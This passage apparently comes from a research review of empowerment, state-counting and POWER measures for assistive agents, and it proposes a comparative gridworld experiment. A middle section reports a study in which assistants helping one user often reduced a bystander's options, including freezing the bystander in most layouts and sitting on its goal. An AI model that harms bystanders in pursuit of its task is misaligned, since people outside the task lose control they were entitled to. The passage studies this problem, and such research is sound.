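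Variance can be a misleading measure of options even in a predictable world. If a person can reach any of 21 squares in a row, from 10 to the left to 10 to the right, and ends up on each equally often, the variance is 36.7 and the empowerment is 4.39 bits. If the assistant blocked all but the two end squares, the variance would rise to 100 while empowerment fell to 1 bit. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so two distant squares can give a higher variance than many closer ones.

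Counting the states that a person can reach avoids the second problem but not always the first. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) built an assistant that maximises the number of choices available to another agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes that calculation as simpler than empowerment because it uses only the other agent's states and not its actions. The states that follow can indicate what the other agent is able to do in a predictable world, but in a noisy world they don't show whether the agent chose its destination or ended up there by chance.

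### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues study how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. In their five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers compare the bystander's empowerment over time with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

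They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Increases user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box, because the user had no use for that corner. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

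These percentages count any loss to the bystander, however small, compared with having an assistant that moves boxes at random. A random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander in the corner by accident. Where the figure is 27%, the bystander did at least as well as with random help in nearly three quarters of the layouts.

Yang and colleagues also measure empowerment as mutual information under people's actual behaviour instead of as channel capacity, so a bystander who became more predictable could appear to lose empowerment without losing any options.

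In 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's options.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons includes an agent that maximises POWER, and none gives its occupancy and empowerment agents the same horizon and planning method. The most useful next experiment would compare path entropy, empowerment and POWER agents in the same noisy world, using the same horizon and planning method for all three.

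Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid would need only a few changes to compare the three agents. Researchers could make moves unreliable around one of the two food sources and keep them predictable around the other. Each agent would add up its own score over future states with the same discount factor, and choose its actions with the same amount of randomness. Any single horizon would favour some measure, since empowerment barely distinguishes between safe squares when the horizon is very long, so researchers would need to repeat the test at several horizons. They would also need to repeat it with greedy versions of all three agents.

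They could then score every agent's behaviour on all three measures and give each agent an unexpected new goal partway through. If the empowerment agent roamed as widely as the occupancy agent under these conditions, the earlier contrast would have come mostly from the planning and the randomness, but if it still stayed near one food source, the contrast would have come from the measure. They could also add a second character and let the agents make its steering more or less reliable. This would show which agents protect the character's control and which only make its future harder to predict.
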